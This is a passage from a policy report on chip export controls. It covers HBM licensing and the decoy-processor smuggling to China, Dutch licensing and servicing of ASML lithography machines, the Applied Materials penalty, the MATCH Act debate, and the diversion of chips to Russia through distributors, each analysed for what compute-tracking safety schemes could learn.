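Two of the three large HBM makers are South Korean, so a rule that covered only American exports would have stopped Micron and let Samsung and SK hynix take its customers. BIS therefore placed HBM under its Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips. CSIS explains that the rule covers Samsung and SK hynix because they use American equipment.

Exporters need a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. BIS presumes denial, or approval if the recipient is the local plant of a company based outside those countries. For other destinations, the 2024 rule required a licence only if the exporter knew that the HBM was for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another embargoed country. A South Korean memory maker could therefore ship stacks to a packaging plant in Malaysia without a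 licence if it had no reason to suspect a Chinese buyer.

The duty thus comes from Washington, and South Korea plays a smaller part in it than its market share would suggest. CSIS noted in December 2024 that South Korea had not adopted controls equivalent to the American ones on chipmaking equipment, and thought Seoul might be content to let American law bind its companies because that lowered the risk of Chinese retaliation. The same reasoning probably applies to memory. But the order books, delivery records and employees that could prove a diversion are in South Korea, and BIS needs Korean help to reach them.

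South Korea's customs service does record HBM exports by destination, so a sudden rise in bare stacks going to a country with little packaging capacity would show up in its data. But if a South Korean packaging company attaches the stacks to a processor before export, the HBM figures would not include them.

### The licence exception, condition by condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets some exporters ship older stacks to China without applying for a licence if they meet all of its conditions.

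The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or in one of a group of allied countries that includes South Korea, and must have no parent company in China or another embargoed country.

To qualify for the exception, a stack's density must be below 3.3. According to an analysis cited by CSIS, this limit admits HBM2, a generation introduced in 2016, and excludes all later generations. Officials confirmed to CSIS that they intended to allow HBM2. Under the rule, the country-wide control begins at a density of 2, but stacks between 2 and 3.3 can use the exception. CSIS gave 3.3 as the point where the control begins, which is roughly the practical effect.

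The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly. BIS excludes sales to distributors because it wants the memory maker to know whose product the memory will go into.

Under the 2024 rule, the exporter must ship high-bandwidth memory stacks straight to the packaging site. Only a freight or customs agent hired by the site may handle them on the way. The site can't be a plant that also makes advanced chips in China or another embargoed country.

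A packaging company from the United States or an allied country must confirm in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent the finished chips to the named designer. Any other packaging company, including a Chinese one, must send the finished chips back to the exporter. The exporter counts the HBM stacks inside them, compares the total with what it shipped, and only then sends the chips on to the buyer. In both cases, the finished chip must normally stay below the performance limits for AI processors.

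A gap of more than 1% between the amounts of HBM shipped and returned is a red flag. The exporter must resolve it before sending the finished chips to the designer, or any more HBM to the designer or the packaging site. If the exporter can't explain the gap, it must report to BIS within 60 days of noticing it. The report must include the date, the quantities shipped and returned, the designer, the packaging site, the end use, and the steps the exporter has taken or plans to take.

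Suppose Samsung sends 10,000 HBM2 stacks to a Chinese packaging plant for a Chinese company that designs network equipment, with one stack in each chip. The plant returns 9,700 chips, a 3% shortfall, so Samsung must stop and investigate. The plant may have spoiled the other 300, since few packaging lines waste less than 1% of their chips. But the rule makes no allowance for scrap, so Samsung has to ask for the spoiled chips or some other proof. This is useful because a dishonest plant would most likely report stolen stacks as scrap.

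Here BIS imposed all four duties of a checkpoint. The memory maker must know its customers, refuse the excluded ones, account for every stack, and report discrepancies it can't explain. But BIS applied the strictest version of these duties to the least valuable memory, and expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year. It doesn't require a count for the far larger flow of new HBM to packaging plants outside China, where most AI processors are assembled. That flow would matter most to a safety scheme, since it supplies the companies that train the largest models.

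### The stockpile

The HBM control took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies did not have to comply until 31 December. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates. They put Samsung's total direct supply at 11.4 million stacks and the total from all sources at 13 million. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million processors.

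The 7 million figure is widely cited, but it comes from this one outside estimate. AI Frontiers also reaches 13 million, by adding 6 million stacks that Huawei and Baidu had bought earlier, but it probably relies on the same analysis. It attributes all 13 million to Samsung, while Patel and colleagues attribute 1.6 million to other suppliers and routes. Patel and colleagues also say the rush lasted a whole quarter, so the total is more reliable than the figure for a single month.

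The one-month delay only partly explains the rush. According to AI Frontiers, American officials had been signalling for nine months that controls were coming. Patel and colleagues argue that Samsung also had a commercial reason to sell to Chinese customers, because it had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western AI processors. AI Frontiers recommends that BIS give almost no notice in future, even if this displeases allied governments. Giving so little notice would have reduced this stockpile, but it would be harder to do with South Korea, whose companies make most of the memory and whose officials would have to help enforce the rule.

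Most of these sales were probably legal for Samsung at the time, but US rules had restricted Huawei's purchases of foreign-made chips since 2020. Patel and colleagues believe that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. If so, better vetting could have stopped some of it even before the new rule, since a buyer ordering millions of stacks should be able to name the processors they are for. A duty to report sales would also have helped, because BIS would have seen the surge in monthly figures from three memory makers while it could still shorten the deadline.

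### How much HBM China makes

The stockpile gave Huawei time, but its future HBM supply depends largely on CXMT, which is now trying to make HBM3E, the generation in many of the AI processors Nvidia sells today. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT had begun producing it in small quantities. According to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), Reuters reported in late October that fuller production would start within two months, although only 20% to 30% of the chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. At a 25% success rate, CXMT has to make 400 stacks to get 100 good ones, while SK hynix needs about 143.

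CXMT decided to start producing HBM3E at yields that would normally be too low for volume production. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, saw this as a sign of how short of memory China is. According to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November. Huawei was nevertheless shipping its own HBM without saying where it came from.

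AI Frontiers expected Chinese companies to make about 7 million stacks in 2026, while Patel and colleagues expected only about 2 million from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. The low yields in October fit the lower forecast better, as does a later Epoch AI estimate of Huawei's 2026 production, based on where the memory for each type of processor would come from.

| Processor | Huawei's estimated output in 2026 | Source of the memory |
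|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not standard HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | What is left of the Samsung stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of these processors lack true HBM. Of the 750,000 that have it, about two-thirds depend on foreign stacks, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will have only Chinese and smuggled memory. The estimates are rough, but they suggest the export control has worked as intended. Huawei's total output for 2026 comes to less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship. With Chinese memory alone, that share could stay around 1% through 2028, and even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as China produced that year, the share would reach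 only about 11%.

A safety scheme would also have to look at absolute numbers. By Epoch AI's comparison, 80,000 of the 950DT processors have about as much computing power as 40,000 Nvidia H100s. A company could train a large model on that many processors, and nobody outside China would have a record of them.

### Memory sold on processors that nobody wants

In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described how some of the missing memory may be reaching China. A smuggler runs what looks like an ordinary chip design company. Its processors are too weak for data centre use, but they give it a reason to order HBM. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and South-East Asia attach Samsung and SK hynix memory to them. Exporters declare the finished package as a processor, and its low processing power keeps it outside the limits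 on AI chips. Workshops in mainland China then remove the memory and throw the processor away.

BIS ruled out this case when it decided that controls on the finished product were enough. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* questions whether the packages qualify for the exclusion, because processing is hardly the dominant function of a product whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. That is a strong argument, but the exporter makes the classification first, and a customs officer sees only a processor with a low performance figure. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*, the processors also stay within South Korea's limits. Anyone who knows that the memory is meant for a Chinese company would still be breaking American rules, but a packaging company that believes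 the cover story might not be.

According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), a broker in Shenzhen said that a single HBM3E stack cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, smuggling can be profitable even though many stacks crack or warp during removal. If a smuggler paid $500 for each stack and ruined two out of three, each surviving stack would have cost $1,500. Even after packaging and transport, the profit would probably be large.

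The price also helps explain why Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find the memory for its processors themselves. A 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, and an HBM3E stack holds 24 or 36, so each processor would need four to six stacks. At $4,000 each, the stacks would cost $16,000 to $24,000, which is around the $20,000 price that Epoch AI assumes for the entire processor.

Samsung and SK hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK hynix added that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. Both statements could be true even if the smuggling account is entirely accurate, because the memory makers would have sold to a design company outside China that had a real product.

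The evidence is thin, however. The Information relied largely on anonymous dealers and said that the extent of the smuggling was unclear. TechRadar noted that the account gave no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or figures for failed removals. Stan, TechRadar and Tom's Hardware all relay the same investigation, so they don't independently confirm it. Samsung and SK hynix memory has turned up inside Huawei's 910C processors, but it could have come from the stockpile.

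A similar case makes the story more believable. According to TechRadar, SemiAnalysis described it in April 2025. CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung's HBM in Greater China, supplied stacks to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for others. Faraday had the packaging company SPIL combine them with a cheap processor die, and the packages went to China. Faraday denied breaking any export rules or having ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." The smugglers in the 2026 account say that workshops are doing just that, though with heavy losses. Patel and colleagues believed that the CoAsia and Faraday trade had ended by September 2025, partly because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. The revenue evidence is indirect and would not show whether other companies had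 taken over the method.

### Which duty would have caught it

Counting stacks would not have caught the decoy processors. The invented chipmaker Alder, described earlier, ran into trouble because memory for 1,000 processors was missing from the packaging company's storeroom. With the decoys, if the memory maker ships 50,000 stacks, the plant attaches them all, apart from normal scrap, and they leave in finished packages. An exporter applying the count from the HBM licence exception would find that the numbers matched. To catch the diversion, somebody would have to follow the finished processors to the buyer and check that they were running in a server.

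The exception's other conditions would have worked only slightly better if BIS had applied them worldwide. The ban on distributors would have blocked the 2025 route through CoAsia. But the design company in the 2026 case appears to have ordered the HBM itself, for its own product, and had packaging companies attach it, so on paper it was the kind of customer BIS wanted memory makers to sell to.

The foundry rule might not have stopped it either. An approved packaging company could truthfully vouch for such a weak processor, and the rule would not apply at all to a processor made with an old enough process.

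Vetting could have worked if the supplier had asked about the product as well as the company. A decoy package has far more memory bandwidth than its processor needs. Nvidia's B300 has eight terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for 13.5 petaflops of processing power (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), or about 0.6 terabytes per second for each petaflop. The Ascend 950DT, which has much less processing power, has about 2. A decoy with a single HBM3E stack delivering one terabyte per second and a processor with a hundredth of the Ascend's power would have a ratio of 50. Some chips for networking or scientific work also have a lot of memory and little processing power, so a high ratio doesn't prove that a package is a decoy. But it is a good reason to ask who is buying the processors, and a smuggler would struggle to produce a genuine customer.

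The packaging company was better placed than the memory maker to notice. It handled the processor, and it knew how the parts fitted together and, in many cases, where the finished packages were going. AI Frontiers reported that the earlier schemes attached the memory loosely so that it could be removed easily, which an engineer at the plant could see from the package design. The memory maker knew only what its customer told it, and it might not have noticed an unusual volume. If Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 processors with smuggled memory is right, and each needs four to six stacks, they would take 320,000 to 480,000 stacks in a year. Nvidia's processors for 2026 need about 47 million. Like the Sophgo orders at TSMC, the smuggled stacks would be about 1% of the business or less.

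The memory maker has more power to act on a suspicion, though. A smuggler turned away by one packaging company can try many others, but only three companies make HBM. While memory is scarce, any of them can demand the processor's specifications and a letter from an end customer before delivering, and lose little if the buyer walks away. The packaging company could then check the specifications against the parts it receives. Neither company is currently required to make these checks. Memory makers would also have to report refusals, or the smuggler could go to another one.

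AI Frontiers proposed part of this in February 2026, nine months before the decoy story appeared. It wanted BIS to issue red-flag warnings to chipmakers, packaging companies and other vendors about orders in which the HBM would be easy to remove. The warnings would cost little and would change the legal position of a packaging company, which could no longer ignore a suspicious design and claim that it hadn't known. They would not help much against a smuggler who attached the memory properly and accepted more breakage, which he could afford at $4,000 a stack. A test based on the ratio of memory to processing power would be harder to get around, because a smuggler would have to pay for a better processor and soon run into the limits on AI chips.

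AI Frontiers also supported rewarding whistleblowers with money from the penalties, as a bill in Congress would do. Rewards suit this case well because several people at a packaging plant would have to handle a product that made no commercial sense, while BIS is unlikely to notice it from a distance. Any safety scheme that tracked memory only as far as the packaging plant would also miss the smuggling, since its records would show the stacks installed in processors too weak to train anything.

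## Lithography and other chipmaking machines: licences, servicing and resale

Chipmaking machines are much harder to lose track of than memory stacks, which can cross several borders attached to worthless processors. Judging by ASML's results, the average lithography system cost about €75 million in 2025. The company had €32.7 billion in sales that year, of which €8.2 billion came from servicing and upgrades and the rest from 327 machines. Buyers also need a specially built clean room for each machine.

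Owners also depend on ASML long after the sale. A lithography machine must place each pattern within a nanometre or two of the ones beneath it, and it needs new parts, software and visits from engineers to keep doing so for years. Service and upgrade sales grew 26% in 2025, about twice as fast as sales of machines. ASML attributed this partly to the growing number of machines in use and partly to some customers using theirs more. So the company has some idea of how heavily customers use its machines, as well as where the machines are.

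Machines for steps other than lithography are easier to lose track of. An ion implanter, which fires charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, costs a few million dollars, and competing manufacturers would gladly supply one instead.

### Which machines need a Dutch licence

The Netherlands requires export licences for ASML's EUV machines and for its immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines than other DUV machines because a film of water sits between the lens and the wafer. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) lists the immersion models as the NXT:1970i, 1980i, 2000i and later models.

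Dutch officials define the immersion machines by two measurements, one of which is resolution. They calculate it by multiplying the wavelength of the light by 0.25 and dividing by the lens's numerical aperture, which describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. A machine is covered only if the result is 45 nanometres or less. The most advanced DUV machines use 193-nanometre light, and a quarter of that is 48.25. A lens working through air has an aperture below 1, so a machine without water always has a result above 48 and needs no licence under this test. Water raises the aperture to 1.35, which brings the result down to about 36.

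The other measurement is overlay error, or how far out of line a new pattern can be with one that the same machine printed earlier. SMIC prints its finest layers in several DUV passes, and small errors between them can ruin the circuit. From September 2023, the original Dutch rule, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), covered machines with errors of up to 1.5 nanometres, which meant the 2000i and later models. A year later the Netherlands added machines with errors between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, which brought in the 1970i and 1980i. ASML had previously applied to the US government for licences to ship those two.

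In November 2025 the EU added the more precise machines to its common list of dual-use items. *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), published in the Staatscourant, removed them from the Dutch list and kept the 1970i and 1980i on it. The Netherlands still decides on ASML's licence applications, but it can no longer end controls on the more precise machines by itself.

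The Dutch rule also covers upgrades. *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), in the Staatscourant, extended it from April 2025 to some inspection and measuring tools, software that optimises DUV patterns, and any equipment designed to make a controlled immersion machine process at least 1% more wafers an hour.

That threshold makes sense given how much a single machine can do. Suppose an immersion machine exposes 250 wafers an hour for 6,000 hours a year, and each AI wafer passes through it 50 times. The machine can then handle 30,000 wafers a year. At 20 good dies per wafer, that makes 600,000 dies, enough for 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use two each. A 1% upgrade would add 3,000 processors a year. These are invented round numbers, and a real plant spreads the work over many machines, but a licensing office clearly has little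 room for error.

### What the customer declares and who decides

The Dutch trade minister grants or refuses the licence, and the customs service (Douane) handles the application. The exporter fills in a form, *Aanvraag Vergunning uitvoer geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, giving the recipient, the end user if different, the country of final destination and the end use. It attaches the contract and a statement of end use certified by an official body, in many countries the chamber of commerce. By applying, the exporter promises to deliver only to the parties named in the licence, and to hold the shipment if it has reason to believe that the machine won't reach them.

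One licence can cover several shipments, the minister told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. The government can attach conditions to a licence and withdraw it if the exporter gave false information, somebody broke the conditions, or foreign and security policy requires it. It has partly revoked a licence for the 2050i and 2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

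The ministry expected only about 20 licence applications a year under the 2023 rule, so officials can study each one closely, which would be impossible with millions of memory stacks.

In his answers to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said that the country's export controls are not a ban, do not single out any country, and require officials to judge each application on its merits. ASML therefore needs a licence to ship an EUV machine to TSMC in Taiwan, just as it would to ship one to SMIC in China. But only shipments that leave the EU count as exports, so ASML can deliver the same machine to a plant in Ireland or Germany without a licence.

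A safety scheme could build on this procedure, since one office already handles sales to both friendly and unfriendly countries. The form would need different questions. Applicants are asked to describe the end use as specifically as possible, but the form's example of a good answer is "production equipment for semiconductors". An official could not tell from that whether the plant will make phone chips or AI processors. A safety regulator would want to know which chip designers had booked the plant's capacity, and to be told when that changed.

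In a reply to the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur, ASML (2025) said that suppliers cannot assess whether a particular Chinese chipmaker belongs under export controls, and that national security is a matter for governments. The company earns more if it refuses fewer customers, but the argument is reasonable. The Dutch system follows it, since ASML collects the facts and the minister decides. Under the American foundry rule, by contrast, a foundry's judgement can be enough to release a shipment. The Dutch approach is practical for ASML because there are so few shipments to decide on.

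### Servicing as leverage

Although the Dutch rules do not license servicing separately, they cover specially designed parts for the controlled machines and the software and technology needed to use them. ASML therefore needs a licence for much of what its engineers take or send to a plant outside the EU, which gives the government some control over machines that ASML sold years ago. A member of the Tweede Kamer (2024) asked whether the government planned to stop renewing licences for spare parts for machines already in China.

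Withholding parts affects machines that are already producing chips, whereas blocking the sale of a new machine affects output only after a long delay. Many machines could be affected, since China accounted for 33% of ASML's sales in 2025 and Chinese plants will be running those machines for many years.

The pressure would take effect gradually. An owner who expects trouble can stockpile parts, strip an idle machine to repair others, or hire engineers who know the equipment. The machines would probably lose precision before output fell, which would hurt SMIC's advanced chips more than its simple ones.

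If ASML stops servicing a plant's machines, the government loses its leverage and also a source of information, because ASML's engineers see where a machine is, what condition it is in and whether somebody has moved it. For AI safety, it would make more sense to continue service but make it conditional on something useful, such as a yearly count of wafers. Some treaty proposals go further and would have inspectors monitor the machine makers themselves.

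### Resale and missing parts

ASML sold 27 used systems in 2025, and plants can also sell machines to each other. The Dutch rule is weak on resale outside Europe because it bans only unlicensed exports from the Netherlands. It would not cover a plant in Malaysia selling its 1980i to a buyer in China, for example. Licence conditions or American re-export rules may still forbid the sale, and the new owner would need parts and software from ASML, which ASML would need a licence to supply. Controls on servicing therefore help to enforce controls on resale.

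The most serious allegation about a whole machine remains unproven. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives in June 2026 that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it. A few weeks later, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that the Dutch authorities had no grounds for enforcement at that point. He would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence. Without evidence, the accusation is hard to believe, because ASML would have had to lose track of one of the most closely watched machines in the world, and the new owner would have had to run it without ASML's help.

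Parts are easier to divert. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, September 2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that the leading Chinese-made DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If so, somebody must have taken the lenses from ASML machines or diverted them before they reached one, though there is no confirmed case of a reseller supplying them. An owner who dismantled an old machine could sell its lenses, and ASML might notice only that the machine no longer needed servicing.

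According to a Dutch press report, at least 170 spare parts for ASML machines had entered Russia since the start of the war in Ukraine. Dutch ministers could not confirm the number, but they acknowledged that strategic goods were reaching Russia despite sanctions. They gave no figure for the ASML machines still in use there, so even the government of ASML's home country may not have a full public account of older exports.

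### How Applied Materials supplied SMIC through South Korea

In the best-documented leak, a toolmaker itself made the illegal shipments. On 12 February 2026 BIS (2026) announced that the American company Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary would pay about $252 million for illegal shipments to SMIC, the second-largest penalty in the agency's history. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) lists 54 completed shipments of ion-implanting equipment from South Korea to SMIC between March 2021 and June 2022, plus two attempts. The equipment was worth $126,250,150 in all, and the penalty is exactly twice that, the most the law allows. Applied Materials admitted the conduct.

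The company used to build this equipment in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and ship it straight to SMIC. In spring 2020, expecting restrictions on some Chinese customers, it began planning what it called a "dual-build" process, in which it would start each order in Gloucester, finish and test the equipment in South Korea, and ship it to China from there. On 25 September 2020 BIS told the company that it needed a licence to supply SMIC with such equipment. The next day a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive on [South] Korea". BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

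The company's trade-compliance group believed that work done in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product that American rules no longer covered. That test comes from customs law and is not in the export regulations. BIS considered the equipment American throughout because nearly all the parts, including the foreign ones, had come from Gloucester to fill orders from SMIC. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually overrode the block whenever a shipment passed the group's checklist.

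Applied Materials had applied for licences and risked losing business while it waited. In January 2021 a manager warned that competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately. Losing SMIC's implanter orders would have cost the company $112 million to $150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business would have cost it more than $1 billion.

Vetting could not have helped here, because the company knew who the customer was and where the equipment was going. Reporting every shipment to BIS probably would have helped, since dozens of deliveries to a listed company from a site that had mainly refurbished old implanters would have stood out within months. The penalty came more than three and a half years after the last completed shipment, and it did not remove the machines from SMIC's plants. BIS now requires the company to audit its exports to China for 2026 and 2027, and can activate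 a suspended three-year export ban if the company fails to pay the penalty or deliver the audits.

### From a delivered machine to a finished processor

A lithography machine starts to affect the supply of AI processors more than a year after it arrives. The table gives a rough timeline for a new EUV machine in an existing plant. The assembly time is Intel's figure for ASML's newest type, and the other times are estimates.

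| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Assembling the machine in the plant | About 6 months |
| Testing and tuning it until it can print saleable wafers | 2 to 4 months |
| Making the processor dies, layer by layer | 3 to 4 months |
| Packaging the dies with memory, and testing them | 1 to 2 months |
| Building the servers and delivering them | 1 to 2 months |
| **Total** | **13 to 18 months** |

An older type of machine would take less time to install, and a new plant would add years of construction.

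Because of this delay, an embargo today has little effect on the processors a rival will have next year. The delay also lets a Chinese manufacturer that expects a ban order machines early, as Huawei and others did with memory in 2024, and use them for decades. A government that wants quick results has to restrict parts and service, or the memory and dies themselves.

Because of the delay, a regulator that knew about every machine delivery would see new manufacturing capacity coming more than a year ahead, early enough to prepare. But it would learn even less about any particular model from a machine delivery than from a memory shipment. Reporting is therefore the most useful safety duty for a machine maker, since refusing a sale on safety grounds would mean guessing, years ahead, how unknown buyers several sales down the supply chain would behave.

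### Does denial buy time or speed up Chinese toolmaking?

The US Congress is considering a much stricter policy than the Dutch one. The bipartisan MATCH Act would direct the US government to press allies to adopt country-wide controls on important chipmaking machines, covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others. Officials would refuse licence applications by default. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, allies would have 150 days to comply, after which Washington could restrict their companies directly.

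The draft MATCH Act would ban the export of all immersion DUV machines to China, as van Gerven (2026) reported in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the draft could also require a licence, with a presumption of refusal, to maintain machines already in place at certain customers. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, roughly everything it expects to sell in China this year. 葉 reported a lower estimate from JPMorgan, a loss of 10% of ASML's revenue in 2028.

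Senator Pete Ricketts, who leads the effort, argues that keeping advanced machines out of China is necessary to stop it from building its own chip industry. But ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the bill would speed up Chinese development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

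Dassen has an obvious commercial interest, but the mechanism is plausible. A new toolmaker needs a working plant that will tolerate an unreliable machine and report its faults. SMIC has little reason to do that for a Chinese competitor while it can still buy from ASML, which a ban would prevent. Stanciuc reported that Huawei is already funding Chinese lithography companies and pushing their machines into SMIC. The Applied Materials case also supports the argument, because the company expected to lose the business for good if SMIC switched to another supplier.

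Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put their output at five a year, against ASML's 130. By the calculation above, five machines as good as ASML's could expose enough wafers for well over a million Ascend 910Cs a year. The Chinese machines are unlikely to be that good yet, and SMIC would need to trust them with its most difficult layers. Chinese toolmakers have done much better in etching and deposition, where James found that they now outsell the American company KLA.

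Chinese EUV machines are much further off. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said had 90% Chinese content. It produces 15 watts, whereas ASML's production machines use hundreds. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production, with problems of power and long-term stability still to solve. The light source is also only one part of an EUV machine. China has an EUV prototype, but James reported that it has not made any chips. Jo (2026) was similarly sceptical in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

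If Li's estimate is right, China will not have EUV machines in volume before about 2029 to 2031, and AI processors made with them would come at least a year later. Denial began in 2019, so Chinese foundries will have gone without EUV for ten years or more. China would probably have tried to build its own machines anyway, though perhaps with less money and urgency. On EUV, the argument that denial buys time is clearly the stronger one.

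The case for extending the ban to every immersion machine is weaker. Chinese plants already own many, so the ban would mainly limit expansion, and it would give Chinese toolmakers the customers they most need. It would still hurt for several years, because five machines a year cannot replace what ASML sells there. Its value depends on how much more the next few years matter than the 2030s. A ban by one country would achieve the least, since SMIC could buy from a competitor elsewhere. That is the best argument for the bill's insistence on including allies and their toolmakers, such as Japan's Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon.

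The allies are resisting. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament in November that the restrictions go "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Supporters tried to attach the bill to the annual defence budget law to pass it before the end of 2026, but IO+ reported on 8 December that it may slip into 2027 (*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

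An embargo and a safety scheme conflict most over servicing. To slow China down, it makes sense to withdraw ASML's engineers from SMIC's plants and let the machines there deteriorate. But those engineers are among the few outsiders who regularly see how much advanced manufacturing equipment China has and how heavily it is used. If they left, Chinese toolmakers would gradually take over the maintenance and would answer only to Beijing. Korean-owned factories in China, which have had their own pre-approved status under American rules, would be a partial exception.

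## How ordinary chips reached Russia through distributors

ASML sells a few hundred machines a year and usually knows which plant has each one. Manufacturers of ordinary chips sell billions of parts, many of them through wholesalers, and know far less about where they end up. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested whether these manufacturers could keep their products from reaching a banned user through several resales.

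The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several other governments, often called the sanctions coalition, restricted exports of chips and other electronics to Russia. Most of these chips are cheap parts that also go into cars and household appliances, but Russia needs them for missiles and drones. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ukrainian officials had documented 2,797 foreign parts in Russian weapons by early 2024. About 95% came from companies based in the coalition, and 72% from American ones. Russia could have bought some of them before the war, but Conflict Armament Research, which examines captured weapons, told US senators in 2024 that a growing share of the American chips had been made after the invasion.

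### From the factory to the missile plant

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer sells 100,000 microcontrollers, the small chips that run washing machines and car windows, for $3 each. The buyer is an authorised distributor, a wholesaler that stocks the manufacturer's chips under contract. The manufacturer knows this distributor well and has the right to audit it.

The distributor sells 4,000 of the chips to a trading company in Hong Kong, which says they are for air conditioners. The distributor checks the company's name against sanctions lists and finds nothing, because the company is three months old. It may report the name to the manufacturer in its point-of-sale data, the record of which customers bought which parts.

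The trading company resells the chips to a second one, which has no contract with the manufacturer or the distributor. The second company sells them to an importer in Moscow and ships them from a warehouse in Shenzhen. The importer then supplies them to a missile plant. The manufacturer loses track of the chips two sales before they reach Russia.

The Hong Kong order is worth $12,000, which is about average. In the first ten months of 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion of high-priority goods, the parts and tools that matter most to its arms production. It made these imports in more than 800,000 transactions, averaging about $11,000.

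Bilousova and colleagues traced the goods using Russian customs records. For each stage, the table shows the share of import value by the location of the company or site.

| Stage, January to October 2023 | Sanctions coalition | Largest others |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's headquarters | 44% | China 41% |
| Factory | 21% | China 63%, Malaysia 6% |
| Company that sold to Russia | 10% | China 38%, Hong Kong 31%, Turkey 7%, UAE 3% |
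| Place of final shipment | 5% | China 53%, Hong Kong 23%, Turkey 5%, UAE 5% |

Products of coalition companies made up 44% of the goods, but only 5% of the goods were shipped from coalition territory, where customs officers could have stopped them. Many had never been in coalition territory, because coalition companies also use factories in China and elsewhere. Hong Kong companies sold more goods than were shipped from Hong Kong, so some of them probably sold goods that went directly from mainland China to Russia. The largest seller had less than 2% of the trade, and Russian arms companies were seldom listed as importers.

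### How much got through

Russia's imports of these goods averaged $1.04 billion a month before the controls. They fell to $565 million a month between March and July 2022, then returned to $1.04 billion for the rest of the year. For the first ten months of 2023, Bilousova and colleagues give a monthly average of $932 million, 10% below the level before the controls. Dividing their ten-month total by ten gives $877 million, which is 16% below, but on either figure Russia had recovered most of the trade.

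Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024), in *Using the financial system to enforce export controls*, also found imports close to their pre-invasion level. According to a FREE Policy Briefs summary of their figures, imports totalled $12.5 billion in 2023, 2% below the pre-war level. Of these, 56% came from mainland China, 19% from Hong Kong, 6% from Turkey and 4% from the UAE.

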